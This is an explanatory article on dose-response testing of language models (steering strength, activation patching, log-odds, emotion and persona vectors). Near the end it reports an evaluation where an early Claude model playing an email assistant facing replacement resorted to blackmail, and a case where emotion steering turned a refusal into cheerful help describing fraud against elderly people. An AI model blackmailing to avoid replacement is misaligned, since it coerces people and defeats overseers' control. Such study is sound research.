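# Perturbation-response tests of language models: does the inside change in proportion to what is done to it?

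## What a perturbation-response test measures

In a perturbation-response test, a researcher changes one thing by a known amount and measures how much some quantity inside a neural network, usually a language model, changes in response. The researcher might change a number in the prompt, add a vector to the network's internal state, or alter the training examples. Researchers run these tests to find out whether the model's internal response is orderly and whether it is related to what the model then writes.

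In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X between safe and dangerous amounts. They recorded how closely the model's internal state matched patterns they had previously linked to particular emotions, and the match varied with the dose.

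### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position.

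Layers revise the list by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the step, which in simplified form is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Anything a researcher adds to it at layer 10 stays in the sum and enters the input of every later layer, unless a later layer cancels it.

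Barez and colleagues report that models sometimes encode a recognisable concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers in an activation. A toy activation might have only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is the projection of the activation onto the direction. A probe is a simple classifier or direction that researchers use to read a concept from activations. Its score can be a projection like this one, as it is in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026). Steering means adding some amount of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding two units of the toy direction changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6) and raises the projection from 5 to 7. That rise follows directly from what the researcher added, so the test measures what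 changes afterwards, in later layers and in the model's answer.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation contains enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. Which difference is tested depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence isolates the language. Setting the activation to zero, a technique called ablation, would disturb both.

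### Dose, two readings and a baseline

A complete test has four parts. The dose is the measured size of the perturbation. The internal reading is a number computed from activations, such as a projection. The behavioural reading is a number computed from the output, such as the probability of an answer. The baseline is the pair of readings taken when the dose is zero or harmless.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a second experiment, on preferences, that applied the same design differently. They had the model choose between activities in 4,032 pairings of 64 activities, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

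| Part | Painkiller prompts | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Milligrams named in the prompt | An emotion vector added at half the average length of an activation |
| Internal reading | Projection onto emotion vectors just before the reply | Projection on the words naming the activity, without steering |
| Behavioural reading | None | Elo score of each activity |
| Baseline | The same sentence with a safe amount | Elo scores without steering, and 32 activities left alone |

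Neither test shows how behaviour changes with the strength of the intervention. The painkiller test varies the dose but doesn't measure behaviour, and the preference test measures behaviour at only one strength of steering. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) notes that work on steering has rarely varied the strength systematically, since most of it aims to improve performance on some task.

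Suppose someone completed the painkiller test by also scoring how urgently the reply tells the user to seek help, and suppose that an internal reading for fear and the urgency both climbed with the number of milligrams. At least two causal arrangements would produce that result:

- Chain: dose → internal state → behaviour. The state that the probe reads makes the reply more urgent.
- Fork: dose → internal state, and separately dose → behaviour. The model retrieves the fact that the amount is toxic, and the urgency comes from there. The fear reading rises alongside and contributes nothing.

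The two curves would look the same either way. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a mixed case, in which one component affects the output directly while a second takes the first one's output as input and boosts or cancels its effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish this case from a chain. That requires path patching, a variant in which the copied activation reaches only one chosen later component.

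### Why observation is not enough

Without a perturbation, one could still train a probe on a model's activations to separate prompts that it refuses from prompts that it answers. High accuracy would show that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that anything there produces refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate this limit. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the same warning about probes in general and calls for causal tests to follow them up.

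Graded prompts solve only part of the problem. Because the researcher sets the number of milligrams, there is good reason to say that the dose changed both the internal reading and the behaviour. But nobody has intervened on the internal state, so the link between the internal reading and the behaviour is still a correlation, as it was for the refusal probe.

Experiments have found this gap in actual networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers and split the model's activations into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped far more answers than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the gap in both directions in image models that count objects. A probe could read the count accurately from some final-layer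 activations, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Patching middle-layer activations did flip the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them.

An orderly internal structure doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, either. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, borrowed methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size, and found that models space numbers, durations and distances internally on a roughly logarithmic scale. But the two models given behavioural tests performed at chance when comparing durations and distances. Cacioli also pushed activations along a magnitude direction at four doses and compared the effect with pushes along ten random directions. The magnitude direction had 4.1 times the effect of the random ones in early layers, where the spacing was least orderly, but only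 1.2 times in later layers, where it was most orderly. A straight-line push may miss some more complicated use of the later layers, but in this experiment orderly spacing was a poor guide to where the models use magnitude.

The preference experiment shows what an intervention adds to a correlation. Before any steering, the projection onto the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo scores at 0.71, and the projection onto the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered with each vector. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, those with stronger correlations also had larger steering effects (r = 0.85). This is much better evidence for a causal chain than the correlations alone, but the experiment compares different emotions at one steering strength,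 so it doesn't show how the response changes with dose.

### Three places to perturb

Perturbing the input tests whether an internal quantity tracks some piece of content. It requires no special access to set the dose, and it keeps the model close to ordinary use. But changing the prompt alters many things inside the model at once, and *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* observes that the results are often sensitive to wording.

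Perturbing the activations tests only whether changing a given internal state, with the prompt held fixed, changes the output. Steering and patching are both tests of this kind, and they risk pushing the model into states that no prompt would produce. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared prompts meant to prime an emotion with injections of the same emotion at graded strengths. For gratitude, the weakest injection scored below the real prompt on a check of whether the priming had worked, and the strongest scored above it. At the strongest setting, though, the researchers could parse only 72% of the replies, so an average over those replies describes a selected group.

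Researchers can perturb a model's training to study where a response came from and whether the model would still show it after learning from different material. They can add or remove examples, or train a behaviour in, and then repeat the readings on the new model. This is slow, since each dose may need its own training run. Barez and colleagues describe methods that avoid some of this retraining by estimating how a model's parameters would respond to a change in the training data.

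### Origins in the study of brains and sentences

Neuroscientists and psycholinguists disturbed sentences by measured amounts before anyone did this to language models. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while showing them twelve-word sentences in which neighbouring words had been swapped one, three, five or seven times. After seven swaps, one sentence read "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts". The blood-oxygen response in the brain's language areas stayed level throughout. A separate group of 76 people rated how natural the sentences were on a seven-point scale, and their ratings fell at every step, by about 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 points.

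The design already has a dose, an internal reading, a behavioural reading and a baseline, and its results show how much depends on the choice of internal reading. The signal stayed level in the language areas but rose with the scrambling in four other regions, which respond to mental effort generally. The level signal has more than one explanation. Mollica and colleagues took it to mean that the language areas combine words into meanings without relying on word order. Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, showed that people can repair such local swaps as they read. Sentences presented backwards, which keep the same words next to each other but are hard to repair, produced a relatively low response.

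Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language models in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, citing Mollica and colleagues as a precedent. They mainly tested BERT, a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, which is small by later standards. They perturbed sentences from a corpus of parsed English in three ways. First, they shuffled a sentence in blocks of one to seven words. Second, they swapped two spans that either were whole phrases or cut across phrase boundaries, with lengths matched. Third, they swapped two adjacent words that were either close together or far apart in the sentence's grammatical tree.

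Their internal reading was the distance that a layer's representation of the whole sentence had moved:

D(ℓ) = ‖Z(ℓ) − P⁻¹Z̃(ℓ)‖ / √(Td)

Z(ℓ) holds the activations for the original sentence at layer ℓ, rescaled so that every dimension has the same spread, and Z̃(ℓ) holds those for the disturbed sentence. P⁻¹ puts the words back in their original order, so that a word doesn't count as changed just because it moved. T is the number of words, and d is the number of values per word, which is 768 in BERT. A result of 0 means no change, and we would expect a result near √2, about 1.41, if the disturbed representation were drawn at random, independently of the original.

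Shuffling single words distorted the early layers. Shuffling larger blocks barely changed those layers and distorted only deeper ones, which suggests that later layers draw on longer stretches of context. Swapping whole phrases distorted the layers less than swapping spans of the same length that broke phrases up. The adjacent-word swaps come closest to a dose-response curve, because each one exchanges a single pair of neighbours but the number of phrase boundaries it breaks varies. Distortion grew with that number, more strongly in later layers.

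Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together in ordinary text, which might have explained the result without any grammar. When Alleman and colleagues accounted for this, the last-layer effect of breaking a phrase shrank by about a quarter but remained clear. They also ran the tests on untrained networks with random parameters and report a flat distortion trend for every kind of disturbance. The pattern therefore comes from what BERT learned and not from its architecture alone.

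The study did not measure the model's behaviour. It trained probes for grammatical information and found that, for the more complex kinds, larger distortions were associated with less accurate decoding, but probe accuracy is also a measurement of the model's internals. The study left the causal connection between the representations and the model's performance to future work.

Once an experiment adds that missing reading and both curves rise with the dose, the internal state may be driving the behaviour (a chain), or the dose may be affecting each separately (a fork). Even a perfectly proportional rise, with equal steps in the dose giving equal steps in the reading, is compatible with both. To conclude that the internal state drives the behaviour, the researcher must rule out the fork and also show that the rise is not an artefact of the measurement or the intervention.

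## What counts as a proportional response

Before asking what causes a proportional rise, a researcher has to show that the rise is proportional, and several other kinds of curve are easy to mistake for one. The test rests on the gain, which is the change in the reading divided by the change in dose that produced it:

gain = (r₂ − r₁) / (d₂ − d₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the readings at doses d₁ and d₂. A response is proportional if the gain is the same for every pair of doses in a stated range.

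| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| Gain over the step | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A response is proportional if the change from baseline scales with the dose, even when the baseline isn't zero. With a baseline of 10, for example, doubling the dose from 2 to 4 raises the reading only from 16 to 22, but it doubles the change from baseline, from 6 to 12. Because real readings are noisy, a response counts as disproportionate only if the readings deviate from a straight line by more than repeated measurements differ from each other.

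### Curves that resemble a constant gain

A reading can rise at every step while the gain jumps about:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| Gain over the step | – | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

This supports the claim that a bigger dose gives a bigger response. It gives no basis for predicting how much bigger.

A high correlation isn't enough to show that a response is proportional either. In the next table, the reading is the square of the dose, so the gain rises sevenfold even though the correlation between dose and reading is 0.96.

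| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Gain over the step | – | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of 4, but none of the steps has a gain of 4. Steering experiments are usually summarized by such a slope. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two models at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a line to the average response and called its slope "steerability". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure. The slope gives the direction and average size of the effect, whether or not the response is linear.

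A gain measured at a single dose can be even more misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured whole dose-response curves for models steered in ordinary chat and for the same models working as agents that use tools. The ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat should show whether agents amplify steering or dampen it. In all five cases scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108.

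Some responses are linear only for small doses:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 35 |
| Gain over the step | – | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |

Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Cacioli uses this to explain why linear probes can recover numbers that models space logarithmically. But some quantities have no useful straight stretch near zero. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that a little steering in either direction raises prediction error in proportion to the square of the steering strength. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts the added error to about a quarter. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero in the real models they tested.

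In saturation, the gain shrinks towards zero:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain over the step | – | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Sometimes a response levels off because the measurement has reached the end of its scale, as a probability does at 1. The network itself can also cause saturation. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each block of computation and before the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that when a steering vector is long enough to dwarf the original activation, little except the vector's direction remains after rescaling. The output then stops depending on the prompt, and lengthening the vector further changes almost nothing.

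Finally, the gain can change sign:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Gain over the step | – | 4 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern for steering towards personas. As steering strength increased, expression of the persona rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the coherence of the replies fell throughout. An experiment that compared only doses 0 and 4 in the table above would find almost no effect.

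The sign of the response can also differ between inputs at the same dose. Tan and colleagues found that, in several datasets, steering shifted the response the wrong way for almost half the inputs. If half the inputs have a constant gain of 3 and the other half have a constant gain of −1, the average response has a constant gain of 1, even though no individual input does.

### Log-odds and probability

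Whether a gain is constant also depends on the scale of the reading. If an answer has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that each step in dose adds 2 to the log-odds:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Change in probability | – | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

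The gain in log-odds is exactly 2 throughout. Someone who saw only the probabilities would think the model barely responded, then abruptly changed its answer, then barely responded again. For a very small step, the change in probability per unit of log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the middle of the table and about 0.018 at the ends, a fourteenfold difference.

Log-odds are a natural scale for language models. The last layer gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of one answer against another are the difference between their logits. Tan and colleagues chose this difference as their measure because, without the softmax in between, it is likely to be closer to linear in the activations. Using probability would have kept the inputs in the same order but changed the shape of the curves.

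Sampling answers hides even more of the change. If the log-odds of a target answer rise from −8 to −6 between two doses, its probability rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0025, but a researcher who draws 100 answers at each dose will usually not see it at either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly point out that the underlying probabilities can change well before a concept appears in sampled text often enough to count.

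A sudden change in behaviour is not in itself evidence of a threshold inside the network, although networks may also have thresholds. Any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line on some scale, so a proportional response means very little if the researcher chose the scale after seeing the data. The result is meaningful if the researcher chose the scale beforehand for an independent reason, or if the same scale straightens many curves measured under different conditions.

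### Adding up examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) make a claim of that second kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They argue that the effects of two very different doses, the number of examples in a prompt and the strength of a steering vector, add in log-odds.

The researchers used five sets of 1,000 questions, each of which asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona would answer yes to half the statements in each set and no to the other half, so a general tendency to say yes would not be mistaken for the persona. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers measured behaviour as the probability of the persona's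 answer to a new question. They built the steering vector by taking the difference between average activations for contrasting answers, and added it at the single layer where it worked best.

Their model starts from Bayes' rule. Call the persona c and the alternative c′. Then

log-odds of c given the examples = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

The first term is the prior, the leaning towards the persona before any examples. The second is the evidence.

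Every example fits the persona and counts against the alternative, so N equally informative examples would contribute evidence proportional to N. In practice, models gain less from each further example. Earlier studies found that the error on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Summing this over N examples gives approximately A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the evidence as γN^(1−α), where γ is the constant factor.

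For steering, they assume that the model represents the persona along a direction d, and that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation v, of the form w·v plus a constant. Adding m units of d changes w·v by m(w·d), or a·m for short. The original activation v doesn't appear in that term, so the shift is the same whatever the prompt says, which is how a change in the prior would behave. With b for the unsteered prior, the whole model is

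log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example, b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of N.

| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, no steering | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
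| Probability, no steering | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Log-odds, m = 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability, m = 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

One unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every column and lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 16. A second unit would lower it to 4. Each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first replaces 20 examples and the second would replace 12.

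For each model and dataset, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They left out the averages for about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted them from the rest.

| Model | Correlation on held-out strengths | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
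| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |

The account also did well on a three-answer task in which the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits that models already express readily, such as an interest in science (0.87).

### How far the account reaches

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because long prompts push the probability close to 1 for many combinations, and any curve with plateaus in roughly the right places will correlate well with such data. The crossover points are a better test because they depend on where the curve is steep. The fit also uses only four constants for 725 averages, and additivity could easily have failed, for instance if steering had worked only on short prompts. But the held-out data were other steering strengths for the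 same model and persona, and the fit doesn't predict how a new persona will respond.

Averaging could also hide abrupt changes. Each data point is a mean over 100 randomly drawn prompts. If every prompt flipped the answer suddenly, but at a different number of examples, the mean could still trace a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues say their model describes averages best, and the split that Tan and colleagues found between inputs is a reason to take that limit seriously.

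The account also holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, that range is −3 to 3 for the three "dark" personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Between −1 and 1, the effect is roughly linear even in probability. The researchers tried strengths up to 10 in either direction, and at the extremes the answers drifted to chance, even after very long prompts. The rescaling effect that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe would explain why the prompt stops mattering at that point, but not why the answers settle at 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues focused on the range in which the response kept moving one way, so the limits were observed rather than predicted by their model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which builds on the additive account, also confines it to a "local regime" in which the interventions have predictable effects.

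The steering dose is applied inside the model, but the fit uses only behavioural measurements. The experiment shows that the output changes as if something inside the model held a log-odds value to which examples and steering both contribute. It doesn't locate that value, and other mechanisms could also satisfy the equation whose terms are called "prior" and "evidence". *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) treats the mechanism as an open question. It fits the same kind of curve to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompts, then examines whether the fitted constants look more like inference about the graph or like copying of recent tokens.

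Two later studies measured models' internal activations. In one, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read stories and rated how happy, sad or frightening each story was after every sentence. Linear probes on the activations predicted the ratings, and steering the activations shifted the ratings. This is evidence that an internal state is connected to the ratings, but it doesn't show that the two change in constant proportion. The researchers calibrated the probes with isotonic regression, which fits whatever rising curve suits the data and would therefore straighten a curved relationship.

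In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a case where the linear assumption fails. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. Steering in a straight line between the ends of that path moved the predicted mean, but the predictions were spread far too widely by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to its correct value.

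The persona experiments involve a choice between two answers rather than a continuous quantity, so a straight line may work well enough there, but how often it does has to be tested. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours and found steering more reliable where activations for and against the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun attributes the unreliable cases to a single direction being a poor approximation of the behaviour's representation.

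*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests the claim that steering changes a prior. A prior should combine with new evidence in a predictable way, so the researchers tested how steered models respond to more evidence. They showed models a record of coin tosses and added a vector that moved the predicted chance of heads as much as a different record would have. Then they appended sixteen new tosses. When the vector was added only once, at the end of the record, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the shift and Qwen3-8B at most 24%. The models kept 42% and 43%, respectively, of the shift produced by real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's shift in place, so the loss came from the new evidence.

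Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering vector in place while the model read the examples, and Li and colleagues agree that this kind of steering acts as a constant offset in log-odds. In the two smaller models, then, the additive equation describes the effect of steering that continues throughout the reading, not a belief that remains after the steering stops. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, where three of every four layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, the added shift persisted at least as well as the natural one.

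### The unit of dose

Changing the unit by a constant factor is harmless. Milligrams and grams give different gains, but if one gain is constant, so is the other. Proportionality appears or disappears when the two units are not in a fixed ratio. Suppose that a reading rises by 1 each time the amount of a painkiller in the prompt doubles:

| Milligrams in the prompt | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
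|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain per 1,000 mg | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gain per doubling | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response is proportional to the number of times the amount doubles, but levels off when plotted against milligrams. There is some evidence for preferring doublings when the numbers appear in a prompt. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where Cacioli found the clearest logarithmic pattern, that pattern accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distances between number representations, while even spacing accounted for 14–32%. The number of digits had a smaller, separate effect, so a step from 900 to 1,000 may shift a reading slightly because it adds a digit. A reading for fear may also follow the medical meaning of the amount, which neither milligrams nor doublings measure.

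The raw length of a steering vector is a poor unit for comparing models, because activations are far longer in some models than in others. Sofroniew and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the vector's length relative to the average activation length at the same layer. Because that average is a fixed number, dividing by it can't change whether a single layer's response curve is straight. Dividing by the length of each prompt's own activation would give every prompt a different dose for the same added vector, and could change how the prompts compare.

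Pinto's measurements show how much the choice of unit matters when comparing models. The top dose was 13 in one model and 4,096 in another. The dose needed for half the full effect fell by 886 units when Gemma-3-12B moved from chat to agent work, but by only 12 units in one of the tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Proportionally, the two shifts were nearly identical, with the dose for agent work about 62% of the dose for chat in both.

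Equal numbers of tokens or examples need not be equal doses, although counting them looks more objective. In the toy version of the persona model, going from 4 examples to 16 changes the log-odds as much as going from 64 to 100. The layout of the text also matters. When Li and colleagues gave sixteen new tosses as a total instead of writing them out, the models' estimates moved about twice as far. When they added the new tosses to the original line instead of starting a new one, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss did not respond to them at all.

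## Graded prompts and the internal readings they produce

Researchers can easily control a number in a prompt, because they can change it and leave every other word alone. Measuring the model's internal response is harder. For the painkiller prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues needed directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to particular emotions, and how they built those directions limits what can be concluded from the resulting curves.

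### Making the emotion vectors

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and noticed. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For most analyses they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

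The vector for an emotion e is a difference between two averages:

v(e) = mean activation over stories about e − mean activation over all 171 emotions

The subtraction takes out whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that other things unrelated to emotion could still move the readings, so they added a second step. They generated dialogues with no emotional content, recorded the model's activations on them, and found the principal components, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough of these directions, u₁ to uₖ, to account for half the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

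v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

For example, if the only neutral direction is (1, 0), removing it from the emotion vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Changing an activation only along the neutral direction then leaves its projection onto the resulting emotion vector unchanged.

The clean-up reduced fluctuations from token to token but didn't change the study's qualitative findings. When Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, it removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. The clean-up can only remove what varies in neutral dialogues, though. It may therefore miss the danger, illness and people with few options that tend to appear in frightening stories, because questions about code or geography contain little of that.

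### What the painkiller prompts support

The researchers read the vectors at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In a separate set of eight prompts, readings at this colon correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon is therefore a reasonable place to look for readings related to the reply.

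Sofroniew and colleagues say in their summary that the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the amount of Tylenol in the prompt increases to life-threatening levels. The response is ordered, but they report no slope or fitted curve and don't claim that each extra 1,000 mg has the same effect. There is no medical reason to expect a constant effect per milligram, since the first few tablets are an ordinary dose and later ones can be fatal.

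Because the wording stays the same, frightening vocabulary can't explain the result, but a larger number might still move the readings simply because it is larger. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence against this from a second prompt, in which a cheerful user says a dose of Tylenol has cured their pain and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit, giving the dose as 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the colon. This fits a model that combines the number with the words around it, though two doses can't show the shape of the relationship between dose and reading.

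A better control is to raise a number that carries no danger. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this in three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompts named rising amounts of Tylenol, ibuprofen or cough syrup, and a control prompt named a rising number of steps. The researchers scored each vector by averaging the changes in its reading for the three drugs and subtracting the change for steps. They then plotted the two highest-scoring vectors beside one random direction. The readings on the two chosen vectors rose with the drug amounts in all three models. Because the researchers had selected these vectors for their high scores, a fairer comparison would be with the two highest-scoring directions from an equally large random collection.

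Prompts can also be graded by emotional intensity. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) supplies short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote at different intensities, such as a betrayal with irreversible consequences and a milder version of the same situation. It also includes emotionally neutral scenes with equally rich detail, since a probe might respond to vivid writing rather than to emotion. If a model detects how strong an emotion is, the reading should rise with intensity, but if it only sorts scenes into categories, the reading should be about the same for mild and extreme anger. The paper provides scenes for this test but does not run it.

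### The same prompts in Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 205,200 new stories and the same clean-up step. Hong used six templates, each containing a number, including the Tylenol sentence with amounts from 500 to 8,000 mg. For each template, Hong read four vectors (afraid, happy, sad and calm), which gives 24 pairs of template and emotion.

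For each pair, Hong calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the number and the reading. This statistic compares only the order of the values, so a reading that rises at every step scores exactly 1, whether it rises in a straight line or jumps at the end.

| Criterion | Pairs that met it | Hong's pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation has the expected sign | 19 of 24 | 17 |
| Correlation is stronger than 0.7 in either direction | 20 of 24 | 12 |

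Twenty pairs had a strong correlation and 19 had the expected sign, so at least one strong correlation had the wrong sign. Between 15 and 19 pairs had both a strong correlation and the expected sign.

If each sign were an independent coin toss, 19 or more correct signs would turn up about once in 300 attempts. The pairs aren't independent, because the four emotions share the same six sets of prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that. The second criterion is weaker still, because any direction that responds smoothly to the size of a number could pass it, even one unrelated to emotion. Hong did not test random directions for comparison.

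The readings that Hong labels cosine similarities run from about −1.5 to 2.0, but a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the large values to the greater length of Llama's activations, but cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that difference would cancel out. The mislabelling may not affect the order of the readings, but it means their sizes can't be compared with Claude's, which run from about −0.08 to 0.08.

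### From readings to behaviour

The preference experiment is evidence that these vectors influence the model's preferences as well as reflecting the content of a prompt. Steering at strength 0.5 changed Elo scores by +212 for "blissful" and −303 for "hostile", and across 35 vectors the effect of steering tracked how each vector's reading correlated with preference (r = 0.85). The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" were about equally strong at every depth Sofroniew and colleagues checked, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

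A strength of 0.5 is also high. When the researchers steered with "blissful" and asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, the model refused at strength 0.1. At 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it wrote about spreading happiness without mentioning fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity. An appendix plots the average Elo change against steering strength, but only for "blissful" and "hostile".

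The study's tests of misconduct used much smaller doses and recorded behaviour at several of them. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. These are the rates at which it resorted to blackmail:

| Steering strength | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
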